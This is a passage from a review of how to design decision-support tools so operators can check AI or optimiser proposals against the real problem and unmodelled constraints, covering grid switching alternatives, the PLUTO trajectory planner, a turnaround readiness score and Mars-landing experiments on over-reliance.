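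Some of what operators need to know concerns constraints. A telescope can see a given object only during certain periods, and bad weather or maintenance may prevent the observation. Operators wanted to see the reasoning behind a schedule, and Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that the interface should show outside factors such as planned maintenance and weather for each telescope. In the group interview, the squadron members sketched a display on a whiteboard. Clicking on an object in the display would open a window with the telescope's site, local time and weather. A grid operator would need similar detail to find out that a substation is closed. Operators also have little or no information about what other sites are trying to observe, so one interviewee wanted to see those sites' schedules too.

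Users also wanted to know which objectives determined a schedule, and to set the priorities themselves. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one of them said. One operator wanted to approve every schedule before it took effect. Operators may know of a political event or a change in their commander's intentions that the software doesn't account for. This knowledge matters when checking whether a schedule fits the problem, because a schedule based on outdated priorities may be wrong even if it satisfies every constraint.

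Interviewees also wanted to know why observations fail. One asked for a preview button to play a tentative schedule forward, because failures occur "for a variety of reasons not obvious to the users". The whiteboard sketch included a timeline with successful past observations in green and missed ones in red. Missed observations are routine and can often be made at the next opportunity, so operators wanted to choose which ones would trigger an alert. Another kind of failure lies in the data. One interviewee said that if two objects swapped places between observations, the current system would misidentify them. An operator who knows this can distrust a track with a long gap, if the display shows the gap.

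Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the requirements by how they might support trust. Supporting trust is different from supporting correct decisions, since a preview that makes operators more willing to accept a schedule helps only if the schedule is sound. The researchers had not yet tested any of the proposed features with users.

### How needs change with the time available

The information operators need also depends on how long they have to decide. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, 2026) studied this at TenneT, which operates the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. They used scenario-based design, in which designers write concrete accounts of people using a future system and use them to develop the requirements and the interface. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and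 regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The paper does not give the number of operators.

The sessions showed that operators' decisions depend strongly on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, but the forecasts differ. The problem is clear close to real time, when little time is left to solve it.

To design for these conditions, Koster and colleagues used the Joint Control Framework, a method for charting what people and automation each do in a shared task. The horizontal axis shows time, and the vertical axis has six levels. From bottom to top, these are physical equipment, specific plans, reusable plans, values, goals and "frames", meaning the kind of situation the operator is in. Each point on the chart marks something that the operator or the AI perceives, decides or does. The lower levels, which include voltage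 and current limits, correspond roughly to the constraint check, and the upper levels, which include goals and frames, to the problem check.

Koster and colleagues charted three scenarios:

- **Real time.** An unplanned outage overloads the grid. The operator looks at existing plans, decides to check them against the most recent data, and restricts a new calculation to one region and a five-minute limit. The aim is a single plan that works now and would survive a further loss.
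- **Later the same day.** The tool forecasts congestion, meaning more power than the lines can safely carry. The operator fixes the configuration of one substation, asks the tool to optimise a second, and repeats this until a series of actions covers the likely forecasts. The tool then reruns the calculation as forecasts change and alerts the operator if the plan stops working.
- **The day before.** Four forecasts all show congestion, but in different places and of different severity. The operator picks two, has the tool find remedies for each, and then tests each remedy against the other forecast. The operator settles on a plan but waits before carrying it out.

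In the invented example, a proposal at 15:30 for an overload at 18:00 resembles the second scenario. The alert would flag the outdated forecast, because the tool would recalculate with the newest one and get 106 MW on the line, but it would not flag the closed substation unless somebody had entered the closure. The real-time scenario also shows that operators still need a problem check when the deadline is short. The newest forecast is usually better close to real time, but a tool may still be using an older one, so the operator first checks the plan against recent data.

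The charts show how designers think operators and a tool should work together. They led to a prototype screen that extends GridOptions, but the paper reports no test of it with users. The finding about time and uncertainty is better supported because it comes from operators' own reasoning, though two sessions at one company are limited evidence for rules about control rooms in general.

### Work domain analysis: starting from the limits of the system

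Work domain analysis starts from the world the operator has to control rather than from the operator's thinking. The analyst asks what the system is for and which physical laws and other limits determine what a human or machine can do with it. Mulder and colleagues arrange the answers in an abstraction hierarchy with five levels. The top level is the system's purpose. Next are the abstract functions, which are the basic principles at work, such as the relative motion of two aircraft. The third level contains the generalised functions, which are the processes that use these principles, such as manoeuvring. The fourth contains the physical functions, meaning the equipment and its capabilities, and the fifth is the physical form, such as the location and state of each object. For any item, the level above shows why it is there and the level below shows how it works.

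They applied this to a future task in which pilots keep their own aircraft away from others without help from air traffic control. The engineers ran many computer simulations of approaching aircraft to find out which principles governed the problem. At first safety was the only purpose, and the simulations produced manoeuvres that were safe but absurd, such as turning by more than 90 degrees or flying back, so the engineers added productivity and efficiency. A tool designed for safety alone would have solved the wrong problem. Using the hierarchy, they also found that earlier cockpit displays showed pilots the other aircraft and the final advice but hid the principles connecting them. The team therefore designed a solution-space display, which shows all the safe and unsafe choices of speed and heading at once.

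As an illustration, the hierarchy for a power grid might run from the purpose of supplying customers safely, through conductor heating and flow switching, down to individual breakers and the condition of each substation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hilliard and colleagues carried out such an analysis, linking the equipment of electricity networks to the networks' overall objectives. The air traffic control interfaces that Zohrevandi describes in *Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on the Decision-Making Process* were also developed from a work domain analysis.

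Designers can check a tool's constraints by comparing the hierarchy with the list of limits in the tool. Mulder and colleagues observe that cockpit automation may take account of traffic but not of terrain. On the grid, the comparison would show that switching needs a working substation and that the tool has no data on the substation's condition. Designers could then add the data or show operators that it is missing. The hierarchy would not show that a crew is in the substation this evening. That information has to come from the maintenance schedule.

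The method is demanding. The self-separation analysis took several years and many revisions. Mulder and colleagues warn that the analyst has to become an expert in the field and that there is no recipe for turning the finished hierarchy into a display. The method also seems better suited to physical limits than to a neighbouring control room's preferences, which no simulation of power flows would reveal.

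### What air traffic controllers asked for

In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) gathered requirements for CODA directly from controllers. CODA is a digital assistant that would take over routine tasks while the controller kept sole responsibility for separating aircraft. Depending on its mode, it lets the controller allocate all tasks, proposes to take a task and waits for confirmation, or starts a task by itself unless the controller vetoes it.

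Eight controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, took part in three workshops between 2023 and 2024. The researchers began with the controllers' current work and its difficulties, to avoid steering them towards automation. They then asked which tasks should always stay with the controller, and what a controller would need to know before handing over a task.

One objection was that "you cannot see what CODA is doing", and controllers also wanted to look up what each task code meant. The explanations in the final design address five questions: what changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next and what the controller can do about it. After the last workshop, the researchers called for a longer or adjustable veto period and for controllers to be able to take a task back until a fixed point of commitment. They also decided to show detailed explanations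 selectively or on request, to integrate the assistant with the radar display, and to treat a task's criticality as dependent on circumstances.

These requirements are mostly about delegating tasks, and they don't help a controller judge whether a proposed trajectory is sound. But the veto period applies to both checks, because to use a right to reject a proposal, the operator needs time to finish checking it before the action begins. The controllers' reluctance to read long explanations also fits the idea that a busy operator needs a few facts at a glance and the rest on request.

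The evidence from the later workshops is limited. Four of the eight experts attended the first workshop, and two different ones attended each of the others, so the conditions from the last workshop are based on the views of two controllers. Veyrié and colleagues also allowed a single comment to change the design if it pointed to a safety problem, such as confusion over who was responsible for a task. This is a sensible way to find hazards, but it doesn't show how many controllers share a view. They present the results as design requirements and do not claim that the explanations improve understanding.

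Watching people at work can reveal things they would not mention in a workshop. Procter (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, reports on an ongoing ethnographic study of how UK air traffic controllers use their current tools. He argues that research on requirements for trustworthy AI typically overlooks how people already deal with problems of trust in everyday work. For example, if controllers routinely cross-check one screen against another, an observer can record this even if the controllers no longer notice they do it. But an observer can study only the tools people already have.

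### Comparing the methods

The two faults in the grid example show where each method is strong. Interviews are a good way to learn that maintenance closures cause trouble, because any operator whose plan has failed because of one will remember it. A work domain analysis should reveal the same need, since switching depends on working equipment. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but the analyst has to understand the grid very well.

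Operators' need to know about the outdated forecast is harder to discover because the tool creates that need. Operators who have always chosen their own forecast have had no reason to ask which one somebody else used. A work domain analysis may miss the need too, since its hierarchy describes the grid rather than the tool. The Knowledge Audit comes closest to solving this because the interviewer describes the planned tool first, but much depends on that description. If the interviewer says that the tool "uses the forecast", few interviewees will ask how often it fetches a new one. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend interviewing each group of users again once MACHINA is in use and they have seen how it fails.

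Interviews with only a few operators are likely to miss some needs. Suppose one operator in five would think of a particular constraint. If interviewees are selected randomly and independently, the chance that none of three would mention it is 0.8³, or about 51%. With eight interviewees, it falls to about 17%. A need that even one operator reports may be real and important, so a small study can justify adding an item to the list of candidates, but not leaving one off because nobody mentioned it.

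The docking study alone produced 116 requirements, more than an operator can check in three minutes. A display that includes all of them may hide the one that matters. Interviews can help to rank them, but experts may misjudge what they would use under pressure.

Establishing that operators need a piece of information also does not prove that displaying it leads to better decisions. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, reviewed 48 articles and concluded that information about a system's limitations and possible failures can increase acceptance and trust. When operators check whether a proposal fits the problem and the constraints, greater acceptance helps only if the proposal is sound. It takes an experiment to find out whether a line such as "Forecast issued at 09:00" helps operators tell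 sound proposals from faulty ones.

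## Technical demonstrations: computing alternatives and constraint reports

A list of what operators need to know is useful only if software can supply the information before the deadline. Some items, such as a forecast's issue time, only need to be looked up. Others must be computed, such as a second way to relieve an overloaded line, the reason one plan scores better than another, or a report on which limits a trajectory stays within. Researchers have built systems that compute each of these and tested them on historical cases, test networks and invented scenarios. No operator makes a decision in these tests, so they show what software can compute but not whether operators would notice the results, understand them or make better decisions.

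### Modelling to generate alternatives

An optimiser normally returns the one solution that scores best in its model. If that solution breaks an unmodelled constraint, the operator has to start again. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA), which researchers developed in the early 1980s for problems such as land-use planning, prepares other solutions in advance. The idea is that no model captures everything, so a solution that scores slightly worse in the model may be better in practice. The method has three steps:

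1. Find the action *x* with the lowest cost *f*(*x*) that satisfies every limit on the list, *g*(*x*, *d*) ≤ 0, where *d* is the data. Call this lowest cost *F*.
2. Choose a margin ε, such as 0.05 for 5%.
3. Search again with a new goal that rewards being different. The limits still apply, and the cost may not exceed (1 + ε)*F*. Repeat this step to get more alternatives.

The two classic ways to reward difference are "hop, skip and jump", which penalises everything that earlier solutions used, and the random-vector method, which gives each decision a new random weight for each search.

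Suppose that in the invented grid example, four actions could relieve the line forecast to carry 112 MW, and the tool's proposed switching is at substation A.

| Action | Flow on the line | Cost of running the grid this evening |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at substation A | 94 MW | €100,000 |
| Switch at substation B | 98 MW | €102,000 |
| Change the output of two power plants | 99 MW | €104,000 |
| Start the fallback plant | 90 MW | €109,000 |

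Switching at A is the cheapest action, so *F* is €100,000. A 5% margin allows costs of up to €105,000, which excludes the fallback plant. Hop, skip and jump first searches for an action that doesn't use A. Two actions qualify. If the search also gives cost a very small weight, it returns the cheaper one, the switching at B. The method then searches for an action that uses neither A nor B and returns the change in plant output. The next search can only repeat an earlier solution, so the method stops with three options.

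An operator who knows that a crew is working in substation A can now choose B immediately, even though the tool's data still doesn't include the closure. This works only if the margin is wide enough, as a margin of 1% would have left only A. The outdated forecast affects every option, as it does with Miller's evaluative AI. If the line will actually carry 124 MW, none of the four actions brings it down to 100 MW.

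Alternatives can also help when the tool's goal is incomplete, because one of them may do better on an aim the model leaves out. However, *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) points out that exploring near-optimal solutions does not ensure that the results reflect what the people concerned want.

### Tests on power grids

Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power*, applied the method to limits that grid software often leaves out. The full "AC" model of power flow is too slow for searching through switching plans, so the software uses a simplified "DC" model that ignores losses and voltage limits. Crozier tested 13 scenarios on two realistic but fictional networks. In all 13, the best plan in the DC model was unworkable in the AC model, even when generators and loads were free to adjust. Crozier then searched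 for alternatives with the same modelled cost and tested each in the AC model. Every scenario had at least eight workable plans, and each round of searching and testing took a few seconds.

The result depended heavily on how the search rewarded difference. On the larger network, with 617 nodes, hop, skip and jump found a workable plan in only two of nine scenarios, because it kept disconnecting lines from a grid that needed more connections. A variant that favoured neither connecting nor disconnecting lines found 5 to 18 workable plans in each of those scenarios, but none in two of the four scenarios on the smaller network. There, hop, skip and jump found more than 20 each time. Crozier chose scenarios in which the ordinary method fails, so the 13 successes do not show how often a control room would need alternatives.

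In these tests, the AC model could discard the bad plans automatically. A program can't discard plans that are unusable because of a substation closure missing from its data, so the operator has to identify them. In *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) propose using such judgements to guide a second search. On each of two standard test networks, they reduced line capacity to cause congestion and generated 100 alternatives within a 5% cost margin. They then ranked the alternatives and used the top ten to generate 100 more.

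In one version of the method, each switch gets a weight equal to its average setting across all the alternatives minus its average setting in the top ten. For example, if a line is in service in 90% of all the alternatives but only 40% of the top ten, its weight is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The search minimises the weighted sum of the settings, so a positive weight pushes it towards taking that line out of service, as most of the top ten do.

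No operators took part, although the approach is called "human-in-the-loop". Six formulas produced the rankings. Two represented expert knowledge by rewarding particular switching actions or sets of actions. Three represented preferences for few changes from the normal grid, little overloading and low overall loading. The sixth tested whether the switching could take place one step at a time, which the model does not account for.

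On the larger, 118-node network, the feedback improved the median result for particular actions, overloading and overall loading, but brought no clear improvement for sets of actions or the order of switching. On both networks, the method failed to find useful alternatives with fewer changes from the normal grid. Bannmüller and colleagues suggest that the preference for fewer changes conflicts with the search, which rewards variety in the switching.

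A real operator would probably give less useful feedback than the formulas did. A formula can rank 100 alternatives instantly and consistently, but a person may manage only about ten. When the researchers used only ten alternatives and a top three, the median result became slightly worse and the best solutions no longer appeared. They also took the "expert" switching actions from the cheapest solution, so the simulated feedback matched what the model already favoured. The tests did not include an operator who wants to avoid part of the cheapest solution because they know that substation A is closed.

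Two other systems are closer to everyday use. One is GridOptions, which also searches for diverse strategies. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes the other, which planners at two European grid operators are evaluating. It sorts switching plans into 552 groups by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many pieces of equipment they reassign. The system compares plans only within their group, so it can keep a plan with a single change even if a more drastic plan relieves more congestion. This gives operators the cautious options that Bannmüller and colleagues' search failed to find.

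The whole process takes less than 15 minutes, including seven to import the grid data. Belgian operators try to settle their switching plans within 30 minutes and German operators take about 45, which leaves 15 to 30 minutes for people to review the proposed plans. That may not be enough time to review them all. In a test on one of the two grids, using data from a single moment on a past day, 133 plans passed the final AC test, so an operator with 15 minutes would have less than seven seconds for each.

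A plan that passes this test and is called "validated" may still not be feasible. The test covers the grid after the loss of single elements, but not short circuits or dynamic stability (whether the grid settles down after a disturbance), because those calculations would take too long. Westerbeck and colleagues rely on operators to study these separately if necessary. The system also treats line limits as soft, since planners can remove any remaining overload later by changing the output of power plants. An accepted plan can therefore still leave a line above its limit, which is reasonable as part of a longer planning process.

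### Explaining why one solution is better than another

An operator who wants to change a proposed solution needs to know which parts of it matter. In 2017, Morin, Thomopoulos and colleagues made an early attempt to provide this information in *Explaining the Results of an Optimization-Based Decision Support System*. They worked with commercial software that many large cities use to control their sewers. The software's optimiser sets gates and pumps to reduce overflows, and the operator can modify its solution.

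The researchers started from the optimal solution for one real weather forecast and created 10,000 variations, each with one randomly chosen setting changed at random. They called a variation unsatisfactory if it scored at least 5% worse than the optimum. They then trained decision trees on 5 to 200 variations to tell satisfactory from unsatisfactory ones, and tested the trees on 9,800 others. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so each path through it can be read as a rule, such as "if gate 7 is more than 40% open, the solution is unsatisfactory" (an invented example). Experts in the field checked the rules, which tended to begin with the gates and pumps that have the most impact.

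Such rules could be useful after an operator discovers a constraint missing from the model. If gate 7 is stuck, the tree can show whether that ruins the solution or hardly matters, but it cannot show that the gate is stuck. All 10,000 variations satisfied the limits in the model, so the rules explain differences in score but not limits. They also depend on the model's weather forecast, and they may miss the effects of combined changes because each variation changed only one setting. Morin and colleagues report promising reactions from analysts and potential users, but they did not test whether the rules improved anyone's decisions.

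Decision trees can also help people choose among many alternatives. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* (Baader, Moret et al., 2026) condenses 441 near-optimal designs for a European energy system without fossil fuels into a few groups. A decision tree separates the groups by bioenergy use, storage capacity and how much heating runs on electricity. A grid operator could use a similar tree to choose first between plans that involve substation A and plans that avoid it. However, the usefulness of the groups depends on the quantities that define them, which someone has to choose in advance.

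*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have rarely shown MGA results to the people who might use them. In the paper's own study, 126 residents of Longyearbyen, a settlement on the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, designed a future energy system for the town. They moved sliders for wind power, solar power, imported fuels and storage, and immediately saw the effects on cost, emissions and other measures. On average, their designs cost 81% more than the cheapest one, but when asked afterwards how much extra cost they would accept, they gave an average of 26%. Many people chose designs that didn't match what they said they would pay, even though the cost was displayed throughout. Vågerö and colleagues question how well the participants understood the extra cost and who would bear it. Residents planning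 a town's future are not operators on shift, but operators could make similar mistakes with a screen that lists figures of merit (quantities that rate a solution) next to each option.

### PLUTO: numerical and semantic verification

The systems so far work with limits that a programmer has already written down. *PLUTO*, which Brosius, Takubo and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets users state limits in plain language. It designs trajectories for a spacecraft that approaches another in orbit. A user might ask for a trajectory that passes within 5 metres of a certain point a third of the way through, with no single manoeuvre above a given size.

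A language model, Claude Sonnet 5 in the tests, turns each requirement into a mathematical constraint and decides which part of the trajectory it covers. A conventional solver then looks for a trajectory that uses little fuel. Some constraints make the problem hard to solve, such as a sphere that the spacecraft has to stay out of. For such a constraint, *c*(*z*) ≤ 0, the solver substitutes a straight-line approximation around the current trajectory *z*₀:

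*c*(*z*₀) + ∇*c*(*z*₀) · (*z* − *z*₀) ≤ 0

It solves this easier problem, takes the result as the new *z*₀ and repeats. Finally, PLUTO plots the trajectory together with the constraints.

Brosius and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking the result. Numerical verification tests whether the trajectory satisfies the constraints as the program has written them. In semantic verification, the user looks at the plots to judge whether those constraints match the original request. A trajectory can satisfy the written constraints even when they don't match the request.

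Suppose a user asks for a "10-metre corridor" and means a round tunnel with a radius of 10 metres. The program instead writes a square corridor, in which the spacecraft may drift up to 10 metres sideways and up to 10 metres vertically. At one point, the trajectory is 9 metres off in both directions. Each number is below 10, so numerical verification passes. But the distance from the centre line is √(9² + 9²), or about 12.7 metres, so the spacecraft is outside the tunnel and semantic verification fails. The trajectory fails the operator's check against the problem because the program solved a different problem from the one the user had in mind. It also fails the check against the constraints because the real limit is an unmodelled constraint.

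The researchers tested PLUTO on 50 requests involving ten types of constraint. Thirty requests contained one type, ten combined two and ten combined three. For each request, they first wrote their own mathematical version and confirmed that it had a solution.

| Outcome | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|
| PLUTO produced a trajectory | 50 |
| The constraints matched the researchers' version | 45 (90%) |
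| The solver met its own criteria for an optimal solution | 42 (84%) |
| The trajectory satisfied everything in the request | 47 (94%) |

Two of the five mismatches were harmless. In one, the program interpreted "corridor" as a cylinder, while the researchers had expected flat boundaries. In the other, it interpreted "gradual" differently than they had. The other three mismatches led to failures. Two involved a request to stay on either side of a forbidden zone. The simple solution is to pick a side, but the program tried to allow both, which made the problem too hard for the solver. In the third, the program began with a correct constraint, ran into difficulty, and kept adding complexity until the constraint was wrong.

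The solver stopped without meeting its criteria in eight of the 50 runs, including all three failures. The 42 runs that met the criteria were all sound. A display could therefore use the solver's status to tell operators which trajectories to examine more closely. But skipping the examination in other cases would be risky. Even if the 50 requests were typical of real use, 42 successes without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7% among runs that meet the criteria. The solver's status also doesn't directly indicate whether a trajectory matches what the request meant. The solver would report success for the square corridor in the example above, because it is easy to solve.

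The tests did not cover impossible or incomplete requests, both of which matter to operators. Every request had a solution, and PLUTO passed if it satisfied the request as written. If a user forgets to mention a limit, neither form of verification will detect the omission. PLUTO does make it easier to add the limit afterwards, because the user can type it in and run the program again without knowing how to write it as an equation.

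No mission planners used PLUTO in the study, so it is unknown how often a person would spot a misread constraint in the plots. According to *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), language models can't reliably detect when they need human help, so the user has to know when to be suspicious.

### Aircraft turnaround: a score with its parts on display

A turnaround is the work done on an aircraft between its arrival and its next departure, such as cleaning, catering, refuelling and repairs. Purohit, Feuerle and Hecker (2026) built a system that warns an airline's control centre about problems before the aircraft lands (*Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*). Machine-learning models estimate the risks of a technical failure, a shortage of supplies and a bottleneck in the work. Fixed rules combine these estimates with other information to produce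 a readiness score from 5 to 99, one of four alert levels and a list of suggested actions.

The score starts at 100 and loses points for each problem. For example, a hypothetical flight loses 18 points for needing maintenance soon, 4.5 for a 50% risk of technical failure, 7 for a 50% risk of a bottleneck, 2.2 for a 20% risk of a supply shortage, 5 for moderate congestion at the gates and 2.6 for a ten-minute delay. Its score is 60.7, which puts it at "Watch", the second-lowest alert level. If a passenger has asked for assistance and nobody has confirmed it, the flight loses another 9 points. Its score falls to 51.7, and the alert level rises to "Priority".

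The screen shows each deduction, which helps with the problem check. An operator who has just heard that the repair is finished can see that 22.5 of the lost points come from maintenance and that the score is out of date. The breakdown can't show factors the system doesn't score. Purohit and colleagues name several, including crew fatigue and informal arrangements between ground teams, and warn that operators may pay more attention to the factors that are scored.

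The researchers tested the system on 1,000 synthetic flights, ranging from routine ones to flights with several problems at once. It rated 370 as Critical, 284 as Priority, 158 as Watch and 188 as Routine. These counts don't predict how many alerts an airline would get, because the researchers deliberately made most of the flights difficult. When they removed maintenance from the score, the number of Critical alerts fell to 79. If a control centre's maintenance data stopped arriving and the software assumed there were no maintenance problems, most of the critical alerts could disappear. The screen should therefore show when each input last arrived.

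The readiness score moved in the right direction in six of eight tests. In the other two, more severe or more numerous malfunctions raised the score at one point, by 0.5 or less. The score then fell by about 17 points when the maintenance rating moved to the next category. The rise is negligible, but the sudden fall means that two aircraft in almost the same condition can get very different scores.

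The study used no airline data and no operators. The synthetic flights and the models that scored them were built on similar assumptions, so the results show that the system behaves consistently but not that its alerts are correct. Purohit and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how many alerts an operator can handle per shift before starting to ignore them, and that the system doesn't help an operator decide which aircraft to deal with first when several are Critical at once. Operators also can't mark a recommendation as inappropriate, add a note or record what they did instead. Purohit and colleagues consider this the most important gap in the interface, because a system that users can't contradict encourages them to rely on it too much. St. John and colleagues had included sticky notes in their naval display in 2002.

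## Controlled experiments: showing the situation before the recommendation

In most of the systems described so far, the operator sees a proposed solution first and then looks for reasons to accept or reject it. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have instead tested having people study the situation and judge it for themselves before they learn what the system recommends. All four experiments used the same simulated task, landing a probe on Mars. The researchers scripted the system's advice, including its errors.

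### Why the operator should judge the situation first

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, base their argument on the OODA loop, a model of decision making whose steps are observe, orient, decide and act. A recommender system takes over the first two steps, collecting data and working out what the data imply, and often suggests the decision as well. The operator joins at the third step as a safety check, responsible for the decision but with little knowledge of the situation. In the invented grid example, the tool has read the forecast, found the overload and chosen the switching before the operator has looked at anything.

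Operators who have not formed their own view of the situation have nothing to compare the recommendation with, so they are more likely to over-rely on it. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that explanations can fully solve this, because the operator has to work backwards from the recommendation to the situation. They draw on naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide under demanding real-world conditions, which emphasises the time and effort people spend judging the relevant information. In the slides for *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) add that the decision itself is often trivial once people have made that effort.

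One remedy is to show operators the information the system used and have them judge it before they see the recommendation. The aim is shared situation awareness, in which the operator and the system have the same understanding of the facts both need. The remedy does not depend on how the algorithm works, so designers can use it even with a neural network that is too complex to explain.

Showing the situation first should help most when a system draws the wrong conclusion from correct data. If the data are wrong, they can mislead the operator too. In the grid example, an operator who studied only the tool's 09:00 forecast could understand the recommendation perfectly and still be wrong about the evening. The operator needs to see the newest forecast next to the old one. The designer also has to add information from outside the tool, such as the maintenance schedule, so that the operator can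 check the constraints.

### The Mars-landing task

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" advised them. A full trial had three steps:

1. **Situation.** Participants saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether the conditions were risky or safe, and then learned the computer's answer to the same question, which was always correct.
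2. **Trajectory.** Participants saw six figures of merit: velocity against altitude, heating rate, total heat load, acceleration, the path over the ground and a measure of confidence in the landing. Shading marked the safe, risky and dangerous ranges. They then decided whether to execute the landing or abort.
3. **Advice.** The computer revealed its recommendation, and participants made their final decision.

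The first step had three versions. In the control version, participants skipped it, as if working with a system that shows only its output. In the second, they looked at the screens, and in the third, they also answered a multiple-choice question about each one, such as "Which satellite is closest to Mars?" The second step had two versions. Half of the participants only looked at the six charts, and the other half also marked each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Combining these versions gave six groups.

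The experiment had two phases, each with 90 adults in the United States recruited through the online platform Prolific. The researchers assumed no knowledge of spaceflight. Participants watched training videos, completed six practice rounds and had to reach a pass mark before the ten trials that counted. In the first phase, the computer's recommendation was always right. In the second, it was right in 60% of cases and failed in a particular kind of weather, which participants had to discover for themselves. Srivastava and colleagues chose 60% because earlier research suggested that unreliable automation starts to affect people when its accuracy falls below about 70%.

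The situation screens help with part of the problem check, since they show the conditions the recommendation is supposed to address. Marking the charts was the closest the experiment came to a constraint check, because participants compared quantities such as the heating rate with a limit. However, the charts showed every limit that mattered, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a constraint the model left out.

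### What the two phases found

The main measure was agreement, or how often a participant made the same decision as the computer. The table gives each effect's *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Effect of situation information | Effect of marking the charts |
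|---|---|---|
| **Computer always right** | | |
| Agreement before the advice | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.089 |
| Agreement after the advice | *p* = 0.93 | *p* = 0.18 |
| Decisions changed to match the advice | *p* < 0.0001 | *p* = 0.52 |
| **Computer right in 60% of cases** | | |
| Agreement before the advice | *p* = 0.21 | *p* = 0.12 |
| Agreement after the advice, all cases | *p* = 0.081 | *p* = 0.34 |
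| Agreement after the advice, wrong advice only | *p* = 0.0006 | *p* = 0.12 |

In the first phase, the computer's advice was always correct, so agreeing with it meant being right. Before seeing the advice, participants with situation information typically agreed with it in 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for the control group. Seeing the situation therefore helped people make better decisions on their own. After they saw the advice, average agreement rose to about 90% in both groups. The abstract of the accompanying conference paper, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, says that the human's overall performance improved, but its conclusions report that final team performance did not improve significantly.

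The same paper treats the control group's more frequent switching to the computer's view as over-reliance. This reading is doubtful because the computer was never wrong in this phase and the control group had more errors to correct. Suppose one person initially disagrees with the computer in three of ten cases and switches in two, while another disagrees in one case and switches in that one. The first person switched twice as often but was no more willing to switch. Srivastava and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that switching may count as good behaviour in this phase.

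The second phase provides better evidence because it included wrong advice. Agreement before the advice was typically 60% to 75% in the control group and 55% to 70% among those with situation information. Neither this difference nor the difference in final agreement across all cases was significant. But when Srivastava and colleagues looked only at the cases with wrong advice, people who had seen the situation information followed the advice significantly less often. This is the strongest result in the series. Analysing some of the cases separately increases the risk of a chance finding, but the result would remain significant even after a strict correction for 20 tests (0.0006 × 20 = 0.012).

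Over-reliance fell but did not disappear as participants received more information about the situation. Average agreement with wrong advice dropped towards 40%, a rate at which a participant would still accept one or two of the four wrong recommendations in ten trials. Agreement with right advice rose towards 100%, so the improvement does not seem to have come from general distrust, though Srivastava and colleagues report no separate significance test for these cases.

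The experiment can't show why the situation information helped. The groups that received it also had to make an extra judgement, and the computer gave them a correct verdict on the conditions. If the computer had just confirmed that conditions were risky and then recommended landing, a participant could notice the contradiction without understanding dust storms or entry angles. A real tool would not come with an always-correct verdict on the situation.

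### Workload and trust

After the ten trials, participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. In both phases, situation information made the task more demanding and effortful. In the first phase, it also made the task less frustrating, and people felt they had performed better. In the second phase, it had no significant effect on frustration or perceived performance. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it raised people's confidence in their own performance in both phases.

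In both phases, people who had to mark the charts reported more mental demand and frustration than those who only looked at them.

The researchers also claim that situation information calibrated people's trust, bringing it into line with how reliable the computer was. Participants rated their trust in the computer's capabilities from −3 to 3. In the second phase, trust fell slightly as people received more situation information. That is the right direction for an unreliable adviser, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.48). *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the 2024 journal version, repeats the claim in its abstract and adds that participants could pinpoint the limits of the computer's capabilities. The measures listed in the 2023 paper do not include a question about when the computer failed. The evidence that people recognised its limits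 is that they followed wrong advice less often, but they could also have done this by judging each case on its merits, without seeing any pattern in the failures.

### Why agreement shows neither awareness nor calibration

Srivastava and colleagues regard 60% as the ideal rate of agreement with an adviser that is right 60% of the time. A participant who judges every case correctly will agree with the adviser in 60% of cases, but a participant who gets most cases wrong can also agree at that rate.

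Suppose the advice is right in six of ten cases, and a participant agrees with *r* of the six right recommendations and *w* of the four wrong ones. The participant's total agreement is *r* + *w*. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right action, so the number of correct decisions is *r* + (4 − *w*).

| Participant | Right advice accepted (of 6) | Wrong advice accepted (of 4) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
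|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every case correctly | 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Accepts 60% of advice at random (average) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Accepts mostly the wrong advice | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The first three participants have the same "ideal" agreement, but one is right ten times and another only twice. The participant who accepts everything has the worst agreement score but still makes more correct decisions than the one who accepts advice at random. A shift in agreement from 70% to 60% could therefore mean better or worse judgement. To tell which, the experimenter has to count how often participants accept right advice and wrong advice separately.

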